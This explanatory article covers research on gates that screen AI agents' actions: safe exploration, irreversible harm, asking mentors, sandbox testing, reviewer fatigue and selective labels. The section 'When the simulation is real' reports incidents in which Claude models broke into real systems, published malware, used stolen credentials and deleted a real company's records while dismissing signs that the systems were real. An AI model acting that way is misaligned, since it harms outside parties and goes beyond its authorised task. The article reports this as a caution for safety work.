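Researchers have since automated more of the overseer's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent oversees a robot learning in the real world and decides when to step in, what correction to make and when to hand back control. It learns these skills while the robot learns its policy, and a human can still take over if necessary.

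### Why playing the baseline may not rebuild the budget

In a conservative bandit, every round of playing the baseline increases the loss allowed for later exploration. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* explains, however, that exploration in an MDP may leave the agent in a state where the baseline itself performs badly.

In the earlier example, the company requires total savings to stay above 90% of the baseline's, so the agent's ordinary work, which saves $200 a day, adds $20 a day to the budget. Suppose the agent tries a new way of organizing the database, which slows everything down for ten days. It goes back to its usual work at once, but during the slowdown that work saves only $100 a day, while the required total still rises by $180 a day. The budget falls by $80 a day, or $800 over the ten days, and takes another 40 ordinary days to recover.

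The algorithm therefore has to allow for the $800 before it tries the new method. It makes a pessimistic estimate of the total reward from every policy it has run and the one it proposes next, accounting for reward lost in moving between states. It explores only if this estimate meets the requirement. In a simulated inventory problem, where a manager decided how much stock to order each month, the algorithm always met the requirement, while the unconstrained version violated it for a significant part of the first 15,000 steps.

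This caution can require more baseline steps than it does in bandit problems. The bound on their number grows like √T, where T is the total number of steps, whereas the bound for the corresponding bandit algorithm hardly grows at all. If the agent works in episodes that always start from the same state, the number of baseline episodes again grows only logarithmically. Without such resets, the proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, which rules out permanent losses.

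### What carries over to language-model agents?

The formal guarantees don't carry over directly to language-model agents, because they depend on a manageable number of states. SafeMDP's area of Mars had 8,400 squares, and part of Zuo and Stradi's regret bound grows with the cube of the number of states. A language-model agent's state includes the conversation so far, every file it can change and everything other people are doing with those files.

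A gate can keep track of a few important facts instead. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a gate that remembers whether the agent has read any data during the session. If it has, the gate treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. This amounts to an MDP with two states, in which the same action is harmless in one and dangerous in the other.

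They replayed 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could identify the action responsible for a successful attack in 29 of them. Their gate would have asked for approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. All 11 additional detections depended on treating a request for a web page as a possible way to leak data. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. The replay couldn't show what the agents would have done after a refusal.

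The idea of keeping a way back also partly carries over. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the world, which may be permanent. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives a language-model agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. This resembles exploration with a guaranteed return, as long as the tool can restore everything the agent changed.

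Simulations can make undoing an action look easier than it is. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), a simple reinforcement learner that could estimate reversibility and roll back its actions had over 99% fewer catastrophic failures in two small test environments. Most of the benefit came from the rollback, and one part of the reversibility estimate did harm when used without rollback. Outside a simulation, a gate can often estimate whether an action is reversible without being able to reverse it.

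Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents use on a five-level scale of reversibility. Of the 203 that do more than read, they judged that only 31 let the previous state be restored exactly, and they put 115 in the least reversible class. These ratings are rough. When one of the authors reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less reversible class.

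Their experiments also showed that undoing an action can do harm. If the agent edits a file, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and the gate restores the original file, the colleague's work disappears. Removing a database table that the agent created may erase a row that somebody has since added. Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover is safe if it can return to its starting point, because nobody else is changing its surroundings. On a shared system, the gate needs to undo the agent's changes while keeping everyone else's. Waghmare and Sufi did this for text files by merging the versions, but someone still had to resolve overlapping edits.

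The gate could therefore start by exploring with actions it has made reversible. Before permitting a deletion, it could save the records and check that it can restore them, then track any later changes to the same data. If the save failed, it would block the deletion. A deletion can be undone only while the company keeps the copy. If the gate discards copies after 90 days and half of the requests for old records come after that, it can undo only half of the mistaken deletions.

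## What follows if a single mistake cannot be repaired?

A gate can undo a deletion if it saved a copy first, but it cannot take back customers' passwords once an agent has emailed them to a stranger. Harm is *irreparable* when no later action can restore the earlier prospects. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* similarly reserves the word "catastrophe" for events that must not happen "even a single time".

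*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of why trial and error fails when a mistake cannot be repaired. An agent has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 every time, and the other leads to a *trap*, a state in which the agent earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In a second possible world, the actions are reversed. The agent cannot know in advance which world it is in, so every method of choosing does badly in at least one of them.

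Suppose a company's database has two upgrade commands, and one of them permanently corrupts the data. If the agent has to run one without knowing which is safe, it can only guess. A gate can usually block both, but then the company never gets the upgrade.

### An agent that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much more general result. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent's *value* is the weighted average of its future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero. An environment is computable if a program could calculate the probability of each possible next event. Computable environments include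 ones that change over time and ones where damage is permanent.

Under this standard, past mistakes don't count against an agent. If it has destroyed the database, it only has to do as well as possible without one. Meeting the standard is still dangerous.

The proof needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call *No Heaven*: no course of action brings the agent's value ever closer to 1, meaning almost perfect rewards forever. The argument then runs as follows:

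1. Suppose the agent runs a certain command only 16 times, although the situation in which it could run the command keeps coming up.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical until the 17th run, after which every reward is perfect.
3. This environment is also computable, so the agent has to become optimal in it too.
4. The agent never makes the 17th run, so its experience is the same in both environments, and its value stays below 1.
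5. In the second environment, the agent could reach a value of 1 whenever the situation came up, just by running the command again. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore run the command infinitely often. The same is true of any longer sequence of actions that a program could specify. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the database, the chance that the database survives is at most 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

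The resulting theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer has a recurring, recognizable opportunity to cause it with some fixed minimum probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second case "incapacitated", because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally find a way to destroy itself. They prove nearly the same result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

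Inaccessibility can be good for a company. If the company keeps a backup that the agent can never reach, the agent can't destroy the last copy of the data, whatever commands it tries. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about parents, who try to give children surroundings that are safe to explore: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not."

### What does a gate lose by giving up this goal?

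The theorem applies to agents that meet a very strong requirement. To meet it, an agent has to allow for the possibility that deleting the production database for the 17th time brings perfect rewards forever. No company needs a gate that meets this requirement. A gate can explore a little and then stop, and the theorem doesn't imply that such a gate will ever cause a disaster.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that is right to stop exploring. A safe action always earns 1/2. A risky action earns 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the risky action already works and a 1/2 chance that it never will, and each reward counts 90% as much as the one before. Trying the risky action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and it fails, the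 chance that it will ever work falls to 1 in 103. Another trial would then have an expected value of 0.455 or less, which is worse than the 0.5 from staying with the safe action.

The agent gives up the assurance that it will eventually correct every mistake. In this example, there is still about a 1% chance that the risky action would have brought benefits later, and the agent will never find out. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

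For a gate, this means some false blocks may be permanent. That is a modest loss if the blocked action would save an employee ten minutes but could destroy the database. The loss is larger if the gate blocks a whole category of useful work.

The No Heaven assumption can also fail for a badly designed gate. If a company rewards the gate only for avoiding harm, the gate can get a perfect score forever by blocking everything, so it gains nothing by exploring. But Cohen and colleagues point out that all the asymptotically optimal agents anyone had designed try everything even when the assumption fails.

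The theorem is less useful in practice over a finite horizon because it includes no deadline for exploring. An agent could block every dangerous command for a thousand years, then start exploring, and still be asymptotically optimal. The theorem therefore has no implications for a gate that a company will replace in six months. If each action in a class has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and the gate permits 100 of them before it is replaced, the total risk is about 1%.

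But the underlying difficulty also arises when the future is finite. In Kosoy's example, an agent that picks the wrong action loses all its remaining rewards, whether it has a hundred rounds left or a million.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a finite number of rounds, T. An agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

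μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. Ordinary learning theory requires the average loss per round to shrink toward zero, which isn't enough here. If the average risk over T rounds is 1/√T, then over 10,000 rounds it is only 1% per round, but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk to approach zero as T grows.

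The agent can ask a *mentor*, who chooses the action for that round. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Advice about one case also has to reveal something about similar cases. If x and x′ are two cases and π(x′) is what the mentor would do in x′, then taking that action in x may add at most

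L × distance(x, x′)

to the risk of following the mentor in x itself. This resembles SafeOpt's smoothness assumption, but it concerns how well advice carries over.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the agent must either keep asking the mentor at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Suppose each case has a single feature between 0 and 1, such as the scaled age of a record, and the mentor either deletes the record or keeps it. Suppose also that the range is split into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own correct answer, and that knowing one answer doesn't help predict the others. If L is 1, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

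If the agent faces a million cases and asks about 1,000 of them, at least 9,000 sections get no advice. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong about 450,000 times. The average mistake has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

### Asking about unfamiliar cases

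Plaut and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could master in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. Some structure of this kind seems realistic, since real employees don't follow rules with 10,000 unrelated exceptions.

A class's *VC dimension*, one measure of how hard it is to learn, is the largest number of cases on which its policies can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, suppose each policy deletes every record older than some cutoff. Any single record could be kept or deleted, but no cutoff keeps the older of two records and deletes the younger, so the VC dimension is 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if cases don't cluster too tightly. If an adversary can choose each case exactly, the class must meet a stricter condition, because the adversary could keep picking ages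 in the range where the cutoff might still lie.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Pick a policy, usually at random according to the weights, and see what action it proposes.
3. Find the most similar earlier case in which the agent asked for help because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action.
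4. If no such case is close enough, ask the mentor and follow the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

Suppose an employee has approved the deletion of an eight-year-old invoice that has a backup. The agent may then delete a very similar invoice without asking. It has to ask before deleting a payroll record with no backup. If the employee chose to keep all the similar records, the agent also has to ask, because only earlier deletions count as support for a new one.

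The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar cases keeps the risk from each mistake low. Together they make both the regret and the share of cases that go to the mentor approach zero as T grows. But the number of features, n, matters a great deal. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million cases, these rates give:

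| Features | Share of cases that go to the mentor | Extra chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 46% | 22% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

The omitted constants could change these figures a lot, but a gate that uses many features to describe each action will still encounter unfamiliar cases for a very long time.

### When earlier actions change later cases

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to Markov decision processes in which some actions are permanent and nobody resets the agent. The agent must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. Its regret is how much less it earns than the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent destroys the database on the first night and the mentor wouldn't have, its regret includes the rewards lost on every later night. Asymptotic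 optimality, by contrast, does not count that loss.

The safety guarantee also protects rewards. Since the agent never observes payoffs, its guarantee has to hold for every payoff function that fits the similarity assumption. Under some of those functions, drifting into situations that the mentor would have avoided is a catastrophe. An agent that is safe under all of them therefore stays close to the mentor's path and earns nearly as much as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues show that the regret in rewards is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem. Because the regret in the catastrophe problem shrinks toward zero, the average loss of reward per step does too.

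They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of similarity, a full view of the current state and a known class of policies. The number of questions it asks grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features. With 100 features and a million steps, it would ask on about 93% of steps, again ignoring constants.

### Other ways to hand over exploration

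Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It usually takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs, but it sometimes lets a mentor act instead, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. It starts with a finite amount to learn, so the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero over time. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor.

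Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. However, its safety covers only exploration, so it could still walk into a trap if it wrongly believed that the action was good.

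*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) adds a safeguard against mistakes that cannot be repaired. Its pessimistic agent hands control to a mentor at random times and whenever it loses confidence that it can earn rewards near the top of the range. If the mentors are safe, the agent avoids the actions they would avoid.

Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* requires less skill from the mentor, here called the advisor. The advisor only has to be *sane*, which means never entering a trap and taking the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It repeatedly samples a hypothesis according to its current probability and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of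 taking it. If so, the agent takes the action, which can't lead to a trap as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. Otherwise it delegates the decision to the advisor.

Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance even if the advisor usually acts at random among safe options. If the agent's horizon is roughly H steps, the bound on the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4), and the bound on regret per step shrinks like H^(−1/4). For 100 million steps, these factors are 100 and 1%. But both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses would multiply them by at least 1,000.

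An earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, also allows for "corrupt" states that affect both the advisor and the reward signal. A gate could face a similar problem if an attacker planted text that misled both the agent and the employee reviewing its proposals.

*Online Learning 2*, an Alignment Forum post that describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's, separates learning from acting. In an exploration phase before deployment, the learner may choose catastrophic options and see the results, because the choices happen in a simulation or human overseers merely evaluate them. The learner can gather many examples of catastrophic choices this way without harming anyone, as long as the simulation or the overseers judge them correctly.

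### What must the mentor know?

| Method | What the mentor must do | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Explore safely and follow one of the policies the agent considers possible | At least the mentor's performance in the long run |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Avoid every trap and sometimes take the best action | Nearly the best possible performance |
| Asking in unfamiliar cases | Follow a fixed policy from a learnable class | Nearly the mentor's safety and, in the 2025 extension, reward |
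| Bandits with catastrophes | Judge catastrophic choices correctly before deployment | Examples of catastrophes that nobody suffers |

A safe mentor may not help a gate reduce false blocks. If an employee refuses every deletion, a gate that always refuses matches the employee exactly and has no regret by Plaut and colleagues' measure, but it keeps every false block. Kosoy's definition of a sane advisor rules out this employee, because such an advisor must sometimes permit the deletion if that is the best action. Permitting it more often lowers the bound on delegations, which rises about 32-fold if the chance falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

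An employee who acts as the gate's mentor can also permit too much. If each of their decisions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a gate that refers 1,000 actions to them has about a 63% chance of causing one, even if it follows every decision.

In most of these models, the mentor decides what to do from scratch, whereas a gate usually asks a person to approve what an agent has proposed. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor might never take a very dangerous sequence of actions, because it is complex and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognize the danger when someone else suggests it. An employee who has maintained a database safely for ten years may therefore be a good mentor but a poor reviewer. Anthropic's testers, who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, were reviewers. A gate could ask the employee how to free up disk space before showing the agent's plan.

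### When there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. For each request, the agent either abstains, which earns 0 and teaches it nothing, or acts, which can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. They assume that acting is beneficial in the most familiar case and that the expected result changes by at most L per unit of distance from it.

An agent that always acts on the first request, however unfamiliar, can provably have an infinite expected loss. This is a serious problem for standard bandit algorithms, which usually begin by trying every option once.

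The paper's own algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar case. It divides the region into small cells and stops acting in any cell where the evidence shows that acting does harm on average. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of requests, which is about 14 for a million requests. If each unit of distance can add at most $100 to the expected loss, the riskiest trials lose at most about $1,400 on average. The algorithm allows mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic, and its average regret still shrinks toward zero for any fixed distribution of requests.

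It can't help if every request is far from anything familiar. Suppose there are 1,000 such requests, and acting is equally likely to gain 1 every time or lose about 1,000 every time. An agent that never acts gives up 500 on average, and one that acts even once loses about 500 on average. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can avoid this dilemma.

In their model, whether a mistake can be repaired also depends on the time horizon. If an agent saves a company $200 a day, a $1 million mistake would exceed a year's savings, but the agent could make up the loss in about 14 years. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the model leaves out harms that no later success can offset. For example, the agent's later savings would not help a customer whose medical record had leaked.

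Refusing to estimate how likely danger is can also hurt an agent's performance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent that plans for both safe and risky worlds without assigning a probability to either. When only 1% of the simulated worlds were risky, the agent had substantially higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents.

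These results mean that a gate should explore irreparable actions by passing them to someone who already knows which ones are safe. If an agent proposes to convert the customer database to a new format and the company can't reverse the change, an engineer who has done the same conversion elsewhere can act as the mentor. If the format came out last week and nobody has used it on a live database, the gate can still escalate the request, but the person who answers won't know whether the conversion is safe either.

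## What can a gate learn without letting the action happen?

An engineer can test a conversion to an unfamiliar database format on a copy of the data. If the copy becomes unreadable, the company has learned about the danger without losing any data. Reviews, delays and smaller versions of an action can also provide evidence at less risk than allowing the full action as an experiment, though they differ in how much we can learn from them about how severe the harm would be.

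### Running the action on a copy first

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2026) tests a gate that tries each action on a copy of the system before permitting it. A language-model agent runs a simulated power grid in which some lines are already overloaded, and fixing the overloads takes several steps. For each step the agent proposes, the gate copies the simulator, runs the step there and calculates the load on every line, which takes 17.5 to 30 milliseconds. It permits the step if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%. Otherwise, the agent proposes another step.

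| Rule for permitting a step | Grids repaired in three chosen scenarios | Grids repaired in all 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Every overload must disappear | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| The total overload may grow by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No line may become newly overloaded or much worse | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The first rule produces only false blocks, because every useful first step still leaves some lines overloaded. The second rule can permit a harmful step. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, a step that changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1 lowers the total from 20 to 19.1 but nearly doubles the overload on one line. A gate that adds different harms on one scale can make the same mistake.

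The copy produces an outcome even for actions that the gate then blocks, so the log includes outcomes for those actions too. But Zhou and colleagues' guarantee requires the live system to respond exactly as the copy does. That was true in their tests, where the "live" grid was itself a simulator. A copy of a customer database would show just as reliably which invoices lose their customer details when the agent deletes a record, but it wouldn't show that a customer will need the record next year or that a court has ordered the company to keep it.

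### Predicting harm from earlier runs

Some actions can't be tested on a copy of the environment first. A company can't duplicate the person who receives an email, for example. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model on records of earlier agent runs. Before each action, the model predicts a compressed description of the situation that would follow, then estimates both the risk of immediate harm and the risk that the run is heading toward harm. The second risk matters because steps that each look routine can together leak a file, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and then creates a public link to the folder.

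On held-out runs from the same collection as the training data, the gate stepped in before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, which Lin and colleagues hadn't used to set the thresholds, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe ones. Each check took about 25 milliseconds.

The risk model learned what counts as harm from labels. A language model proposed which steps were hazardous, and two people reviewed its proposals. Like the blocker trained on Atari games, the risk model inherits any mistakes in its labels. The labels also don't distinguish a $20 loss from a $200,000 one. A learned risk model can therefore quickly apply existing judgments about severity to new cases, but it can't independently check them.

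### When the simulation is real

Testing in a simulation is safe only if the simulation is isolated. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which the isolation failed. Claude models were doing security exercises that involved breaking into a target machine to find hidden text. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

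Anthropic concluded that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real. When its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make that evidence clearer, the model still took harmful actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. A company that lets an agent experiment in a sandbox should therefore block outside connections and test that the block works, because the agent may not notice that it has reached a real system, or may notice and continue.

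Even a properly isolated simulation may not predict what an agent will do outside it. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world. A sandbox gives a gate better evidence about what a command does than about when an agent will choose to run it.

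### Asking people to judge

A reviewer may know things that no simulation contains, such as which customers are suing the company. But reviewers can disagree. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, labeled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden, choosing mainly hard cases. A language model then labeled the same actions while playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one, and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

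The simulated reviewers disagreed mostly about how much risk to tolerate, and collecting more opinions wouldn't settle that.

Reviewers also get tired. Turan modeled a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews (their capacity), then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches only 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews. Turan then varied how many of the 125 actions the gate escalated.

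| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the gate escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, escalating more actions eventually makes the system less safe. That result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan didn't fit to data from real people. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, which is optimistic, since Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw.

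A company could look for false blocks by having an employee review a random sample of the actions its gate blocks. Reviewing all of them could take attention away from the dangerous ones. Suppose the gate blocks 200 actions a day and the employee reviews ten. After a month, the company would have about 300 reviews, enough to estimate how often the employee disagrees with the gate to within about six percentage points, but not to tell which of them was right.

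### Loosening review in steps

Utah is testing a gradual move from opinions to outcomes. In October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and forbids the company from disclaiming legal liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

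The first stage measures how often the AI and the physician agree, while the physician can still stop a bad prescription. The second stage produces evidence about real outcomes but exposes patients to more risk, because a patient may already be using the treatment when the physician spots a mistake.

Another Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, sets conditions for reducing physician review. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, the AI must match physicians' judgment on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random checks follow. The AI can pass the second stage with up to nine disagreements, and even with nine, the 95% upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate is only about 1.6%.

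This is a demanding standard for ordinary mistakes. In the first five months of a third pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Those physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, but with 91% agreement the AI would still be in the first stage under Legion's rule.

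Legion's thresholds provide much less evidence about rare harms. If one request in 10,000 leads to a serious injury, there is about a 12% chance that any of the first 1,250 does. A physician and an AI can also agree on a prescription that turns out badly. To find false blocks, the physicians have to review the requests the AI refuses as well as the ones it approves.

A gate could follow the same stages for deletions. An employee would approve each of the first 250 before it happens, then review each of the next 1,000 within a day, while the company can still restore the records.

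### Permitting a safer version of the action

A gate can also permit something close to the original action. Grid-Agent, an earlier power-grid system that Zhou and colleagues compare with theirs, applies a step and then reverses it if it creates new violations. This reveals a step's immediate effects without leaving new violations in place. On a real grid, though, a line could fail before the reversal.

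Delaying a deletion gives people time to object. Suppose the company hides 300 old records from everyone for a year before deleting them. If a customer asks for one, an employee can restore it, and the company learns that deleting it would have been a mistake. If nobody asks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the chance that someone needs such a record within a year. The test doesn't cover later years, and it won't identify a record that the law requires the company to keep unless someone asks for it. Holding an email in an outbox doesn't give its recipient the same chance to object, because they haven't seen the message.

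Reducing the scope of an action limits the harm while still producing real outcomes. Suppose an agent proposes to delete 10,000 records, 50 of which the company must keep. If the gate lets it delete a random 100, there is about a 40% chance that it deletes at least one protected record. On average, the trial deletes 0.5 protected records, compared with 50 for the full deletion. But a small trial can miss harm that depends on scale. For example, a company might lose one old invoice without consequence but fail an audit if it lost them all.

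A gate can sometimes repair a blocked action. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote a gate's rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. When the gate denies a request, the software searches for a similar request that would serve the same purpose and proves that the rules allow it. They replayed 1,613 denials from simulated customer-service tasks, of which 252 were due to details of the request, such as where to send a refund. The software could repair 88 of those 252, usually in about 2 milliseconds. Sixty-four of these repairs sent a refund to the customer's original payment method.

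Sankar and colleagues ran the search after the tasks, so the agents never received these repairs. During the tasks, the researchers tested a simpler kind of help, a message from the gate identifying the rule an action had broken. Agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action in 48 cases with this message, compared with 34 with a message stating only that the action had not run.

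Repair makes a block less disruptive, but it doesn't show how harmful the original action would have been. The proof shows that the new request complies with the rules, but the rules may be too strict. Sankar and colleagues knew that two of their rules were stricter than the written policy, and those two alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls the gate stopped. Comparing a gate's rules with the policy behind them can reveal likely false blocks without running any actions.

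### Learning from reviewers who disagree

Companies may already have outcomes for some actions that their gate would block, because a more lenient reviewer permitted them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) analyzes when differences in leniency between reviewers can make up for missing outcomes. This requires that cases reach reviewers at random, or at least in a way unrelated to hidden dangers, and that reviewers affect the recorded outcome only by permitting or blocking the action.

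Suppose two employees review similar deletions:

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests permitted | 40% | 60% |
| Requests permitted that did harm | 1% | 3% |
| Harm rate among permitted deletions | 2.5% | 5% |

For every 100 requests, the lenient reviewer permits 20 more deletions and causes two more harms. If they permit everything that the strict reviewer would, these extra deletions do harm 10% of the time, twice the lenient reviewer's overall rate. More generally, the estimate is

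Cov(D · Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

where D is 1 if the reviewer permits the action, Y is 1 if the action does harm, and Z identifies the reviewer.

Chen and colleagues prove that 10% is also the harm rate for all requests only under a further condition, which they consider too strong for most purposes. Roughly, any hidden features that make a reviewer's leniency matter more for some requests than others must be unrelated to how dangerous those requests are. Without this condition, the data only show that the overall harm rate is between 3% and 43%, because the lenient reviewer blocked 40% of requests and anything from none to all of those could have done harm. More requests of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range much. A third reviewer who permitted 95% of requests, with harm in 4% of all requests, would narrow it to between 4% and 9%. But if the company appoints that reviewer to get more outcomes,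 it is exploring.

Reviewers may all block certain kinds of deletion. In such cases, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose treating the experts' consistent decision as if it were the outcome. They studied a child-abuse hotline where workers decide which calls to investigate. If workers almost never investigated a certain kind of call, the method added those calls to the training data as low-risk cases. This made little difference with the real data because workers rarely screened out calls so consistently. It helped much more with partly simulated data in which consistent decisions were always correct.

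For a gate, the same method would label a deletion as harmful if nearly every reviewer blocks it. That label makes sense if the reviewers all know about a court order against it, but if they are all following the same outdated rule, the method adds their mistaken blocks to the training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues left shared bias for later work.

### Why the gate's own mistakes are a biased sample

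A gate's false permits also show what happens when dangerous actions run, at no extra risk, since the harm has already occurred. But they aren't typical of the dangerous actions that the gate blocks, because the gate let them through for a reason. Suppose agents propose 1,000 harmful deletions:

| Kind of harmful deletion | Number proposed | Share the gate misses | False permits | Loss from each |
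|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, such as deleting the payroll table | 900 | 1% | 9 | $10,000 |
| Easily mistaken for routine work | 100 | 50% | 50 | $500 |

The average loss among the 59 false permits is about $1,950, but the average across all 1,000 deletions would be $9,050, so the false permits understate the average loss. They would overstate it if the gate missed the most damaging deletions more often. Propensity weighting could correct this bias if the gate had chosen at random with known probabilities, but a gate that follows fixed rules will make the same mistakes every time.

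The sample also leaves out any harm that nobody notices. Every false permit was an unacceptable action, so collecting more of them can't show what share of blocked actions would have been harmless.

### What to try first, and what stays unknown

| Source of evidence | Main cost | What it can reveal about severity | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions and incidents | Analysts' time | Harm rates where reviewers differ | Actions that everyone blocks |
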